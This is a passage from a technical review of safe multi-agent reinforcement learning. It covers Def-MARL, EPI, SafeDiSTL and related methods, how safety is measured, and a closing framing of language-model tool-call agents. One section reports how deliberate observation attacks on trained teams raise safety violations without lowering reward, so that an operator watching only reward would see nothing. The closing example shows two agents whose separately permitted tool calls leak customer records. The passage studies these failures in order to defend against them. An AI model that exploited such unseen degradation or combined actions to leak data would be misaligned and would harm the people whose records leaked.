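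The baselines were InforMARL with three different penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian with two starting multipliers and a higher learning rate. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and had about as low a cost as those that often broke the constraints. In the corridor comparison, only Def-MARL brought all three robots to their goals. No single baseline setting worked well on every task. Def-MARL used the same settings throughout except for the range of z, the length of training and, in one task, the number of layers in the constraint network. Zhang and colleagues left out MACPO because earlier work had found it slower than MAPPO-Lagrangian and no better.

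Def-MARL also did better than the baselines when they trained it with up to 16 agents, the most that fitted into the graphics card's memory. To test larger teams, they trained a policy with 8 agents and then used it with more agents at the same density:

| Agents in the test | Safety rate, own zᵢ | Safety rate, shared z |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

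At 99.5%, between two and three of the 512 agents break a constraint in an average run. Communication reduces this to about one agent in every two runs, so it matters more here than in small teams. The paper also reports lower costs with communication, but these are hard to interpret because the costs in this test are negative, even though no term in the task's cost formula can be negative.

### Drone trials

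Zhang and colleagues then tested Def-MARL on small quadrotors called Crazyflie drones. They compared it with model predictive control (MPC), a common method in robotics. MPC uses a model of the drones' motion to plan a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. In the centralised version, one program plans for all drones. In the decentralised version, each drone plans for itself and assumes the others will keep their current velocity.

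In the first task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. A run succeeded if the drones covered every goal and none broke a safety constraint. Each method was tested from 16 random starting positions.

| Method | Goals assigned in advance | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | no | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Centralised MPC | no | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| Centralised MPC | yes | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
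| Decentralised MPC | yes | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |

With Def-MARL, the drones learned to cross the corridor one by one. Centralised MPC without assigned goals sent only the nearest drone through. The cost depended on the distance from each goal to the closest drone, so moving the other drones a little did not lower it. Assigning the goals made the problem easier, but one drone still sometimes got stuck behind the corridor. With decentralised MPC, drones entered each other's safety zones when they moved differently than predicted, and the planner then could not find a solution. The drones did not touch, because the safety zones were larger than the drones themselves.

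Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine trials with seven drones in the same space.

In the second task, two drones had to keep a third in view as it flew a figure of eight among obstacles. They also had to stay out of a zone around the third drone. Each method again had 16 trials.

| Method | Runs without a violation | Average steps with the target out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 16 of 16 (100%) | 85.5 |
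| Centralised MPC | 16 of 16 (100%) | 206 |
| Decentralised MPC | 7 of 16 (43.75%) | 251 |

The drones trained with Def-MARL waited on opposite sides of the obstacles and took turns watching the target. Centralised MPC moved only the closer drone, and decentralised MPC made both drones chase the target.

These trials show that the learned policies work on real drones and coordinate well, but there were too few trials to establish a very high success rate. A method with an 83% success rate would still succeed in 16 trials in a row about 5% of the time. The comparison with MPC also depends on how well its optimiser avoids poor solutions, which a better initial plan might improve. The drone trials included no other reinforcement-learning methods, so the evidence that Def-MARL is better than penalties and multipliers comes only from simulation.

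The policies also ran on a laptop rather than on the drones. The laptop received the drones' positions from an external tracking system and sent them their actions by radio. It gave each policy only the information its drone would have had. This tests whether local information is sufficient, but not how well the method works with the drones' own sensors or with delays in communication between them.

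### Where the guarantee stops

Def-MARL's theory assumes an optimal policy, exact value functions, and a system without noise, disturbances or communication delays. Zhang and colleagues state that safety is not guaranteed when training only approximately minimises the losses, as it does with neural networks. Their convergence result guarantees only a locally optimal policy, but the theorem about choosing z requires the best policy for each z. Like DGPPO, Def-MARL has no filter that corrects unsafe actions during a run.

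### A version for continuous time

Def-MARL checks constraints only at fixed time steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, developed a version called EPI for agents that act at irregular intervals. It requires h(x(t)) ≤ 0 at every moment, including between decisions. The bound z then falls continuously:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-l(x,u)-z\ln\gamma.$$

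The last term adjusts z because discounting makes future costs count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, so the term disappears and z falls at the rate the team incurs cost.

In continuous time, the best achievable cost is the solution of a partial differential equation. With a hard safety constraint, this cost can jump at the boundary between states from which the agents can stay safe and states from which they cannot, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly. The epigraph form replaces this cost with a function of x and z that has no jump. Wang and colleagues prove that this function is the unique solution of its equation, in the generalised sense that allows kinks.

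EPI also simplifies the use of z. During training, it computes

$$z^*=\min\{z:\;\max\{V(x),\,J(x)-z\}\le 0\},$$

where V and J are now learned estimates that don't take z as an input. If V(x) is at most zero, the answer is just J(x), the estimated future cost. If V(x) is positive, no z satisfies the condition, so EPI uses the largest value in its permitted range. Training therefore reduces cost in states that look safe and reduces violations in states that don't. Early in training, z* stayed at its upper limit for whole runs. Later, the agents remained safe and z* fell smoothly as they incurred cost.

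The policies don't take z as an input either, so the agents don't have to search for it while they act. But a designer can't make a trained team more cautious by changing a margin like ξ, as they can with Def-MARL. EPI also has to learn models of the dynamics and the cost, which Def-MARL doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues compared EPI with five other methods on six particle tasks and on several versions of the HalfCheetah and Ant robots:

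| Method | Approach | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | trust region | too cautious, with agents sometimes retreating to corners |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian | multipliers | unstable under strict safety requirements |
| A method based on DGPPO | barrier function | fairly safe but cautious |
| EPPO | epigraph form with random z, as in Def-MARL | often stuck at poor solutions |

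EPI had nearly the lowest cost and the fewest violations in every scenario, though the paper plots these results without giving exact figures. It counts a run as unsafe if any violation occurs, which is stricter than counting unsafe agents. Wang and colleagues adapted the baselines to continuous time by adding EPI's loss term for the differential equation. That term had little effect on EPI, whereas removing either of its other two loss terms made performance much worse. The baselines therefore received the least useful of EPI's three loss terms, and part of EPI's lead may come from the other two rather than from how it handles safety.

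Another experiment used values of z above and below z*. Lower values led to many more violations and only slightly lower cost, while higher values reduced violations but increased cost.

EPI has only run in simulation and, like Def-MARL, it assumes deterministic dynamics. When Wang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, a variance of 0.1 made almost no difference. At variances of 0.5 and 1.0, errors accumulated in the training data, and the policies became unstable or failed.

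## Dividing a shared constraint among agents

Suppose one warehouse robot is loading a parcel at a shelf when another robot drives into it. If both receive the same penalty for the collision, the first robot becomes less likely to load parcels, even though it did not cause the collision. This is a credit assignment problem because the shared penalty measures how badly the team violated the constraint but does not show which robot's behaviour should change.

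A safety constraint is harder to enforce when it concerns something the agents share. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the example of three robots that push a package towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but if all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the package gets stuck. SafeDiSTL divides each violation among the agents during training, whereas contracts divide a safety rule among them before training.

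### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "for the first five seconds, the package is always at least 2 cm from every obstacle". Each rule has a robustness score ρ, the margin by which a run meets the rule (ρ > 0) or breaks it (ρ < 0). The score of "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, and the score of "A or B" is the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

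The statement h(x) ≤ 0 has the score −h(x), so the rule that it must always hold has the score

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(-h(x_t)\big)=-\max_t h(x_t).$$

ρ is the worst value of h in the run, with its sign reversed. If the package comes 3 cm too close to an obstacle, ρ is −3.

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) points out the drawback that the score is available only after the run ends, whereas the automata used for shields keep a compact memory of the past. SafeDiSTL avoids this problem by using only "always" rules, which require remembering only the worst violation so far.

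### Splitting a violation between two robots

SafeDiSTL first divides the violation among time steps. As in state-wise constrained policy optimisation, each step's cost Δcₜ is how much that step raises the worst violation so far, so the costs add up to the worst violation of the run.

The method then divides each step's cost among the n agents. It computes how strongly the robustness score of the whole run would respond to a small change in agent i's action at that step:

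$$z_{i,t}=\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial u_{i,t}}\Big\rVert,\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},\qquad \text{charge}_{i,t}=n\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}.$$

The shares w add up to 1, so the average charge per agent is Δcₜ. If no agent has any influence at a step, all agents get equal shares.

A program computes the derivative by working backwards through the simulated run, from the score to the states and then to the actions. This requires differentiable dynamics, so that the simulator can compute how each next state changes with the actions. The exact minimum in ρ depends only on the worst moment, so the program uses a smooth approximation that also gives some weight to other moments. The approximation affects the shares but not the size of the violation.

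For example, suppose two robots carry a beam, one at each end, past the corner of a shelf. The corner is next to a point on the beam one fifth of the way from robot 1 to robot 2. That point moves 0.8 cm if robot 1 moves 1 cm sideways, and 0.2 cm if robot 2 does. The shares are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. Let h be the distance in centimetres by which the beam enters a safety zone around the corner.

| Step | h after the step | Worst violation so far | Cost of the step | Robot 1's charge | Robot 2's charge |
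|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The average of 4.8 and 1.2 is 3, the worst violation of the run. With equal shares, each robot's charge would be 3.

Step 1 has no charge, although it may have started the beam moving towards the shelf. SafeDiSTL also trains a critic to predict each agent's future charges, and makes actions that raise this prediction less likely. A shared Lagrange multiplier sets how much the charges count against reward. The multiplier depends on the undivided violation, so dividing the violation among agents doesn't change how strict the constraint is.

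The gradients determine only which agents are assigned the cost at a given step, not which steps have a cost. If robot 1 shoves the beam and lets go before the beam reaches the shelf, robot 1 has no influence at the steps with a cost and is assigned none of it.

The shares also measure influence rather than fault. In the collision at the shelf, the distance between the robots depends equally on each one's movement, so SafeDiSTL would give them equal shares even though one was standing still. Zheng and colleagues note that their measure ignores the direction of an agent's influence. Including the direction would show each robot which way to move, but not which one was at fault. The method is therefore most useful when agents have different amounts of control over a shared object.

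### Results in transport, navigation and traffic

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks with six random seeds each. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one to three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two gaps while staying close enough together to communicate. In the traffic task, six agents control how many vehicles enter a city centre.

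The table shows results for transport with one obstacle and for navigation. The equal-share variants resemble SafeDiSTL but divide costs equally. For each task, the table includes the equal-share variant with the most safe successes.

| Task | Method | Return | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | MAPPO, no constraint | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Transport | MACPO | 49.3 | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
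| Transport | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Transport | Equal shares | 70.0 | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| Transport | SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| Navigation | MAPPO, no constraint | 130.4 | 51.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Navigation | MACPO | 90.3 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 4.4% |
| Navigation | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 114.1 | 53.0% | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| Navigation | Equal shares | 39.6 | 12.6% | 90.4% | 12.0% |
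| Navigation | SafeDiSTL | 125.1 | 71.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |

The equal-share variants are the best test of the idea because, like SafeDiSTL, they train one network for all agents. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate network for each agent, and the MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline also resets its multipliers before each agent's update, as in that method's original pseudocode. In the transport task, teams with equal shares were nearly as safe as those with SafeDiSTL but rarely delivered the package, as the example of the stuck package would suggest.

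SafeDiSTL's advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian shrinks as the task gets harder. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL teams delivered the package safely in 3.5% of runs, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, but they avoided violations in 17.4% of runs, compared with 21.2%.

In the traffic task, dividing the cost by influence did not help. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, while a variant that divides the cost equally completed 78.6%. Both cut the time above the vehicle limit to 0.5% of MAPPO's or less. The two older methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, completed 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips as MAPPO. Since the equal-share variant also beat them, SafeDiSTL's lead on this task doesn't come from how it divides costs. Perhaps influence matters less here because every vehicle adds equally to the number in the centre.

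A run counts toward the "no violation" column only if it has no violation in any state. The training objective is weaker, since it limits only the average across runs of each run's worst violation, and the multiplier update requires that limit to be above zero.

### When the simulator has no gradients

All three simulators were differentiable, and those for transport and navigation used smooth contact forces. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may be hard to obtain in tasks with a lot of physical contact. They suggest estimating the gradients by changing each action slightly and simulating the run again, but do not report testing this.

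In the transport task, three robots each choose two numbers at each of 500 steps, so a full set of estimates would take 3,000 extra simulations per run. However, only steps that raise the worst violation need shares, and each of those steps takes six extra simulations.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a learned model instead, for automated cars merging onto a motorway. For each action a car could take, the model generates eight possible short futures, and the action's risk is the average cost of the worst two. A car's responsibility is the amount by which its action's risk exceeds the average risk of a safer reference policy. Suppose a car is equally likely to brake, with a risk of 1, or hold its speed, with a risk of 5. With the paper's settings, the reference policy brakes 98% of the time and has an average risk of about 1.1. Holding speed then has a responsibility of about 3.9,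 and braking has none. Unlike SafeDiSTL, this measure would assign no responsibility to the robot at the shelf if it had no safer action.

Teng and colleagues also point out that agents may be unable to make all the required corrections at once. CARGO therefore checks the corrections together before it accepts a policy update, and relaxes them if they conflict. In the densest traffic, every ramp car merged and no cars collided in 31.0% of CARGO's runs, compared with 18.7% for the best baseline. The method still enforces an average cost budget for each car, and its baselines didn't include SafeDiSTL.

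Cao and colleagues' method, LiRA, gives a larger share of the penalty to agents that can yield with little loss of reward, such as a delivery robot without an urgent package, regardless of which agent caused the violation. It finds the shares by running short trial periods of training and estimating how the shares affect the team's total reward, which requires no gradients from the simulator.

In a driving task with four cars, Cao and colleagues report an average total reward of 64.3 for LiRA, compared with 49.7 for equal shares. Safety events fell from 1.02 to 0.89 per thousand steps, against a limit of 1. Results varied widely across the six seeds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. LiRA was also sensitive to its settings. In a building-energy task, it did better than equal shares, but it did worse when the learning rate of the shares was halved. The shares are the same in every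 state, so a robot that should yield in one corridor has the larger share everywhere. The constraint is a cost budget, so this evidence concerns averages.

### Posting warnings before a violation

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) tries to prevent violations through communication instead of dividing the penalty afterwards. Each agent has a network that estimates the probability of a hazard in the next eight steps. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a short message on a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, its intended movement, the hazard probability and a signal about yielding. Each agent reads up to three messages, chosen by how similar the senders' states are to its own. The threshold adjusts so that agents post at about 5% of steps.

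An agent can ignore a warning. The agents learn how to use the messages while a Lagrange multiplier enforces an average budget of 25 per run. Unlike SafeDiSTL's agents, they also need the blackboard after training.

On four tasks with speed limits, Co2PO's best return among checkpoints within the budget averaged 1,709, compared with 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The messages seem to account for this gain. Without the blackboard, Co2PO's return was 1,907 on a HalfCheetah task and 1,365 on an Ant task, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Posting at every step didn't produce the gain either, with returns of 1,915 and 1,284. In these tasks, though, the agents control different joints of one robot, so the results don't show whether separate robots can use warnings to decide who yields.

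Co2PO violates its budget early in training. Its highest average cost on each of the four tasks was between 126 and 154, at least five times the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never exceeded 4. (A summary table in the paper gives an average peak of 231, which doesn't match these figures.) Over all of training, 29% to 45% of Co2PO's test runs exceeded the budget. On one Ant task, Co2PO needed an average of 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to reach a checkpoint within the budget.

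Patel and Truong describe the early violations as a deliberate way to encourage exploration. Co2PO also started with a much lower multiplier than MAPPO-Lagrangian (0.1 instead of 0.78), which may have contributed to the violations. Co2PO's final average cost on the speed tasks was 12.3, within the budget but not zero. In two navigation tasks with hazards, no method reached the budget. These results all concern total cost per run, not safety in every state.

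### One limit for the whole team

MACPO gives each agent its own budget. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a single budget for the team. Suppose six rovers may hit rocks 18 times in total, or three times each. If one rover works among rocks and hits them ten times while the others never do, the team stays within the shared limit, but that rover exceeds its individual one. A team limit therefore permits more policies and can allow more reward. But it has only one multiplier, which penalises every rover for the collisions of one, so it does not solve the credit problem.

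The E2C method combines either kind of limit with a bonus reward for new observations. In the rover tasks, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made a similar observation in the run. The bonus is meant to keep agents from avoiding collisions by standing still, as agents without it did early in training in some tasks. Rewarding random actions, a more common way to encourage exploration, worked badly under a strict limit because the agents couldn't meet the limit and their multipliers kept growing.

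The paper also extends MACPO's bound on cost to team limits, but the new bound is incorrect. It covers the joint action but includes the direct effect of only one agent's policy change. Suppose each risky action by robot 2 costs 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 51% at every step. With γ = 0.9, the expected total cost rises by 0.1. If robot 1's policy stays the same, the bound applied to robot 1 allows a rise of only about 0.04. E2C uses Lagrange multipliers and does not depend on the bound.

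In tests with 6 to 10 rovers, both versions of E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO, with about half the safety cost. The reported reduction of up to 50% in unsafe behaviour is relative to agents without a safety constraint. In one test under a strict limit, constrained MAPPO without a bonus had a slightly lower safety cost than E2C but earned much less reward.

The team limit did better than individual limits in the larger rover teams, but did not differ significantly from them in two of three particle tasks. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) later reported results for two particle tasks, and the team limit did best in one. The main rover tests allowed each team a total cost of 20 to 75. The results are average costs over ten training runs, and they show fewer collisions on average but do not show that any run avoided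 collisions entirely.

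## Measuring how much reward safety costs

The table compares the main methods by what the designer must supply, when safety holds, and how they affect reward. HMM is the method with a learned planner above a fixed safety controller.

| Method | Needed in advance | When safety holds | Guarantee | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | cost signal and budget | from the first update in theory, roughly after training in practice | average cost only, and the proof has a gap | usually low |
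| MAPPO-Lagrangian | cost signal, budget and multiplier settings | after training, if at all | none | depends heavily on the starting multiplier |
| Centralised shield | finite model and safety rule | from the first training step | every path in the model | best safe policy stays available, but only small teams are feasible |
| Local shields | finite model and safety rule | from the first training step | every path in the model | loses safe joint actions that don't fit the masks |
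| Contracts | finite model, safety rule and candidate promises | from the first training step | every path in the model | can match the best safe policy if a contract permits it |
| MADAC | a measurable h | after training | none for the neural-network version | high, but the team can settle on a poor equilibrium |
| DGPPO | a measurable h | after training | only if the learned barrier condition holds in every state | close to baselines that ignore safety |
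| HMM | dynamics and braking limits | during and after training | every moment, under assumptions that hold only approximately in practice | high when the planner can divide up the goals |
| Def-MARL | a measurable h and a rough upper limit on cost | after training | only with exact values and optimal policies | close to the least cautious baselines |
| SafeDiSTL | differentiable simulator and budget | after training, on average | none | fewer completed tasks than without a constraint |

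Every method that guarantees safety in every state from the first training step needs a model of how the agents move. The reward column contains no numbers because the papers' safety and reward measurements can't be compared directly.

### One team with several safety scores

Suppose three drones fly 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. Nothing goes wrong in 96 runs, but in each of the other four, two drones collide and stay tangled for 50 steps. The team is safe in 99.8% of time steps, 97.3% of drones stay safe for a whole run, and 96% of runs have no violation. The average run has two unsafe steps. These figures all correctly describe the same team, but if each appeared in a different paper, they would seem to describe teams of different quality.

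Li and Azizan plot the total violation per run, Zhang and colleagues report the share of safe agents, and Zheng and colleagues report the share of runs that are both safe and successful. Converting one measure into another requires information the papers rarely give, such as how long violations last and whether agents fail together.

Violation rates per time step can be especially misleading because the chance of completing a run without a violation also depends on the run's length. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the team is safe in 99.9% of steps, but only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of 1,000-step runs have no violations. Adalat and colleagues limit runs to 12 steps in their train task and 200 in their warehouse task. With the same chance per step, 98.8% of the train runs and 81.9% of the warehouse runs would have no violations.

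The number of agents matters in the same way. Def-MARL achieved a safety rate of 99.5% with 512 agents in simulation, which means an average of 512 × 0.005 = 2.56 unsafe agents per run. If agents fail independently, only about 8% of runs are fully safe. If every failure is instead a collision between two agents, and collisions are independent, there are 1.28 collisions per run on average and about 28% of runs are fully safe. If all 512 agents always fail together, they do so in one run out of 200, and 99.5% of runs are fully safe.

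The per-agent safety rate is more informative in a small team. If each of three agents stays safe in 98.6% of runs and their failures are independent, all three stay safe in 0.986³ ≈ 96% of runs. Even if the failures are correlated, that share must be between 95.8% and 98.6%.

A perfect safety score is weak evidence if it comes from only a few runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 has a violation, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs with no violations. The main simulations of DGPPO and Def-MARL used 32 starting conditions for each of three training seeds. If all 96 runs had no violations, they would rule out only violation rates above about 3%. Results from three seeds also provide little information about how training with another seed would turn out.

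### Returns that count only within a budget

Patel and Truong combine reward and safety in one number, the feasible return. They define it as a policy's return if its expected cost is within the budget, and as zero otherwise. In the experiments, they report the highest return among all training checkpoints that met the budget.

Feasible return does not reflect how far below the cost budget a policy stays. On the speed-limited tasks, Co2PO had a higher feasible return than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its final cost was eight times as high (12.30 against 1.54). Both were within the budget of 25.

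Picking the best checkpoint also means the score may come from long before the end of training. Unconstrained MAPPO had a feasible return of 866 on these tasks, higher than MACPO's 738, although MAPPO's final cost was 525 and MACPO's was 7. MAPPO's score presumably comes from early checkpoints, before the robots had learned to run fast.

The costs are also averaged over agents, so if one agent in a team of four is unsafe for 100 steps while the others stay safe, the team's cost is 25. The paper's summary table lists feasible returns for every method on the navigation tasks, but according to the text, no method met the budget. By the paper's definition, those returns should not count as feasible.

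### Whether a run ends at a violation

Li and Azizan usually let runs continue after a violation, because ending them would make it harder to separate how well an algorithm earns reward from how well it stays safe. Adalat and colleagues end a run of their car-platoon task as soon as a gap becomes unsafe.

Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 per step and has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step. If runs always last 1,000 steps, it averages a reward of 1,000 and one violation per run. If runs stop early at the first violation, the same policy averages a reward of 632 and 0.63 violations per run. Stopping early lowers its reward and makes it look safer, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

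The effect on reward reverses when each step has a negative reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and a crash ends the run. A robot that crashes on the first step scores −1, while one that arrives safely after 30 steps scores −30. The designer therefore has to add a large penalty for crashing, and the reported reward then depends on the size of that penalty.

### Where the reward goes

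Even with consistent measurements, the difference in reward between a safe team and an unconstrained one has several causes. Suppose the corridor robots are again 7 m apart, and the team earns 3 if only robot 1 holds its speed for another second, 1 if only robot 2 does, and 0 if both brake. If both hold their speed, the team earns 4 but the robots collide.

The constraint itself reduces the reward by 1 here, because the best safe choice earns 3 instead of 4. No algorithm can avoid this loss. The designer can only reduce it by changing the problem, for example with better brakes.

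Under a cost budget, the Lagrange multiplier at the best policy measures how much reward rises per unit of extra budget, for small increases. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of the constraint. If the multiplier is 2, raising the budget from 5 to 5.1 allows about 0.2 more reward. A multiplier from training has this meaning only if training has found the optimum. When the budget is zero, the multiplier can keep growing during training, so a large value may reflect a long training run more than a large loss of reward.

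A team loses more reward if it underestimates the set of states from which it can stay safe. Suppose the robots require a final gap of at least 2 m because their safety estimate is unreliable. Both must then brake, and the team loses the remaining 3 units of reward. The extra cost of a larger safety margin in Def-MARL is a loss of this kind.

Some methods deliberately give up reward for safety. Conservative Safety Critics, a single-agent method in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, trains its safety estimate to overstate future costs and resamples any action whose estimated cost is too high. As a result, the agent also avoids some safe actions.

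Better information about which states are safe can reduce the reward lost to safety constraints. SNO-MDP, another method in the survey, first expands the region it can certify as safe and then seeks reward inside it. Its final policy is provably close to the best safe policy, under assumptions about how smoothly safety and reward vary.

The team can also lose reward by failing to coordinate, even when the safe joint actions are known exactly. If the robots settle on robot 2 holding its speed, they earn 1 and give up 2. If neither can rely on the other to brake, both brake and they give up 3.

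Brorholt and colleagues divide the team's safety rule into separate rules for each agent. This can cause the same loss of reward if the separate rules, taken together, are stricter than the team's rule.

### A test with a centralised safe optimum

When both robots brake and earn nothing, the outcome alone doesn't reveal whether they were too cautious or failed to coordinate. In a small finite task where every agent sees the full state, a designer can find out by comparing four rewards:

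1. A is the best reward that any joint policy can earn without the constraint.
2. B is the best reward that any safe joint policy can earn. To find it, a program computes the largest controlled invariant set, removes every joint action that could leave it, and solves the remaining problem by dynamic programming.
3. C is the best reward that a central controller can earn if it uses only the joint actions that the method's own safety estimate accepts.
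4. D is the reward that the trained team actually earns.

A − B is the reward lost to the constraint itself, B − C is the loss from using a safe set that is too small, and C − D is the loss from poor coordination and incomplete learning. In the corridor, a team that knows the safe set but settles on robot 2 has A = 4, B = 3, C = 3 and D = 1. A team that requires a final gap of 2 m has A = 4, B = 3, C = 0 and D = 0. If the method classifies unsafe actions as safe, C can be larger than B. A high D may then come from breaking the constraint, so the comparison is only useful together with a safety test.

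B is a fair target for such a team because independent agents can carry out an optimal deterministic joint policy. If agents see only part of the state, part of C − D may come from missing information, and no learning algorithm can recover that part without communication.

B takes too much computation to calculate in large tasks. Adalat and colleagues instead use the centrally trained Shielded-Joint-PPO as an upper reward baseline, but a learned baseline may fall well short of the true optimum. In one of Melcer and colleagues' tasks, agents with local shields even earned more reward than agents with a centralised shield. The experiments with MADAC, DGPPO and Def-MARL have no centralised safe baseline. They compare the methods with unconstrained learners or fixed penalties, which gives at best a rough estimate of the total loss, A − D.

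Counting permitted actions is easier, but it doesn't measure lost reward. Adalat and colleagues define an agent's permissiveness as the share of its available actions that its mask allows. In their foraging task, when both agents stand beside the food, a mask that excludes only "load" has a permissiveness of 83% but yields no reward. A mask that allows only "load" has a permissiveness of 17% and yields the full reward.

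### When safety costs nothing

The constraint itself does not reduce the maximum achievable reward if one of the best unconstrained policies is already safe. For example, the corridor robots lose no reward at 100 m if the best plan is to brake early anyway. On ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' MIT map, shielded teams earned less reward than unshielded independent learners, which also had no collisions in evaluation, so avoiding collisions did not require the lower reward.

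If a robot earns reward mainly for running fast, a speed limit must lower the reward it can earn. If a safe team earns as much reward as an unconstrained one on such a task, the unconstrained team has not learned to run as fast as it could.

Differences between learning algorithms can easily hide how much reward is lost to safety. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compares four trained safe methods on a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents. Under normal conditions, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a safety cost of zero and a reward of 618.7. MACPO had a cost of 66.1 and a reward of 526.3, and a version of HASAC with Lagrange multipliers had a cost of 26.9 and a reward of 542.7. WCMASAC had the highest reward, 632.9, with a cost of 7.2. The safest policy therefore had nearly the highest reward, but this doesn't show whether it lost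 reward to safety, because the methods also differ in how well they learn the task.

The choice of reward measure can also hide how much performance a safe policy loses. Zheng and colleagues state in their abstract that SafeDiSTL retains the performance of unconstrained policies. In the transport task with one obstacle, its return was 94% of unconstrained MAPPO's, but it delivered the package only 56% as often. The return apparently gives a lot of credit for partial progress, which has little value if the package isn't delivered. The abstract's ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. In the hardest transport task, SafeDiSTL's safe-success rate was 1.6 times that of the best constrained baseline, but the two rates were only 3.5% and 2.2%.

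An apparent trade-off between safety and reward can come partly from the training signal, so violations under one method don't prove that the task requires the trade-off. Zhao and colleagues report that standard constrained methods can fail to eliminate violations even with a cost threshold of zero. AutoCost, a single-agent method, searches for a better cost function by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the most successful ones. Agents trained with the resulting cost functions performed well and had no violations after training.

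### When observations are wrong

A safety score from undisturbed tests reveals little about how a team behaves when its sensors are wrong. Zhu and colleagues disturbed the observations of some agents after training, within fixed limits, on simulated running robots, the robot hand and a road junction. In the hand task, deliberate disturbances to three of the six agents had these effects at their worst:

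- MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4.
- WCMASAC's rose from 7.2 to 26.3.
- HASAC's, with multipliers, rose from 26.9 to 50.1.
- MACPO's rose from 66.1 to 129.8.

None of the four teams lost reward in these tests, so an operator who watched only the reward would have noticed nothing.

MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero under random noise within the same limits, so a test with random noise alone would not have revealed its weakness. MACPO's cost rose to 128.8 under random noise, almost as much as under deliberate disturbance, and its reward fell slightly.

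These results describe a worst case, because Zhu and colleagues assumed full access to the trained networks. They didn't test shields, contracts or barrier functions. A shield that receives the true state would still block unsafe actions, but a local shield that relies on its agent's disturbed observations could permit them. Ordinary sensor errors can also be serious, as they were for the payload-carrying drones trained with DGPPO.

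Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one while the team operates, so that a mismatch can trigger an alarm even if reward stays normal. They also suggest training policies to react less to small changes in their observations, which has made single agents more robust. They tested neither defence on teams.

Protecting against sensor errors can reduce reward. Suppose the corridor robots measure a gap of 7 m but may be wrong by up to 1.2 m. The true gap could be 5.8 m, in which case they would collide if either held its speed for another second. Both therefore have to brake, and the team earns 0 instead of 3. More training would not recover that reward, but a more accurate sensor would.

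## Tool calls as actions: stating the constraint for language-model agents

The agents so far have been robots, vehicles and machines. A language model can also act by writing a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, such as read a file, change a calendar entry or make a payment. When several of these agents share files and accounts, one agent's call can make another's unsafe, just as one corridor robot's speed determined whether the other had to brake.

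Suppose a company runs two such agents. Agent A can copy customer records into a shared workspace, where colleagues need them for a report. Agent B can send the workspace to an outside partner, who may read anything except customer records. The team earns a reward of 3 the first time A copies the records and 2 the first time B sends the workspace. Each action is allowed on its own, but if A copies the records and B then sends the workspace, the records leak to the partner.

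### The parts of the Markov game

An action is a tool together with its arguments, which *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) writes as a pair (d, u). Running the call returns feedback, such as text or an error code, and leaves the environment in a new state. The arguments are part of the action because safety can depend on them. For example, sending the workspace to a colleague is harmless, but sending it to the partner may not be.

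| Markov game | Two-agent example |
|---|---|
| State x | contents of the workspace, what the partner has received, permissions, scheduled jobs |
| Joint action u | A's call and B's call |
| Transition f | what the file system and mail server do with the calls |
| Reward r | 3 for the first copy, 2 for the first send |
| Constraint function h | 1 if the partner has received customer records, −1 otherwise |
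| Observation oᵢ | the tool results and messages that agent i has received |

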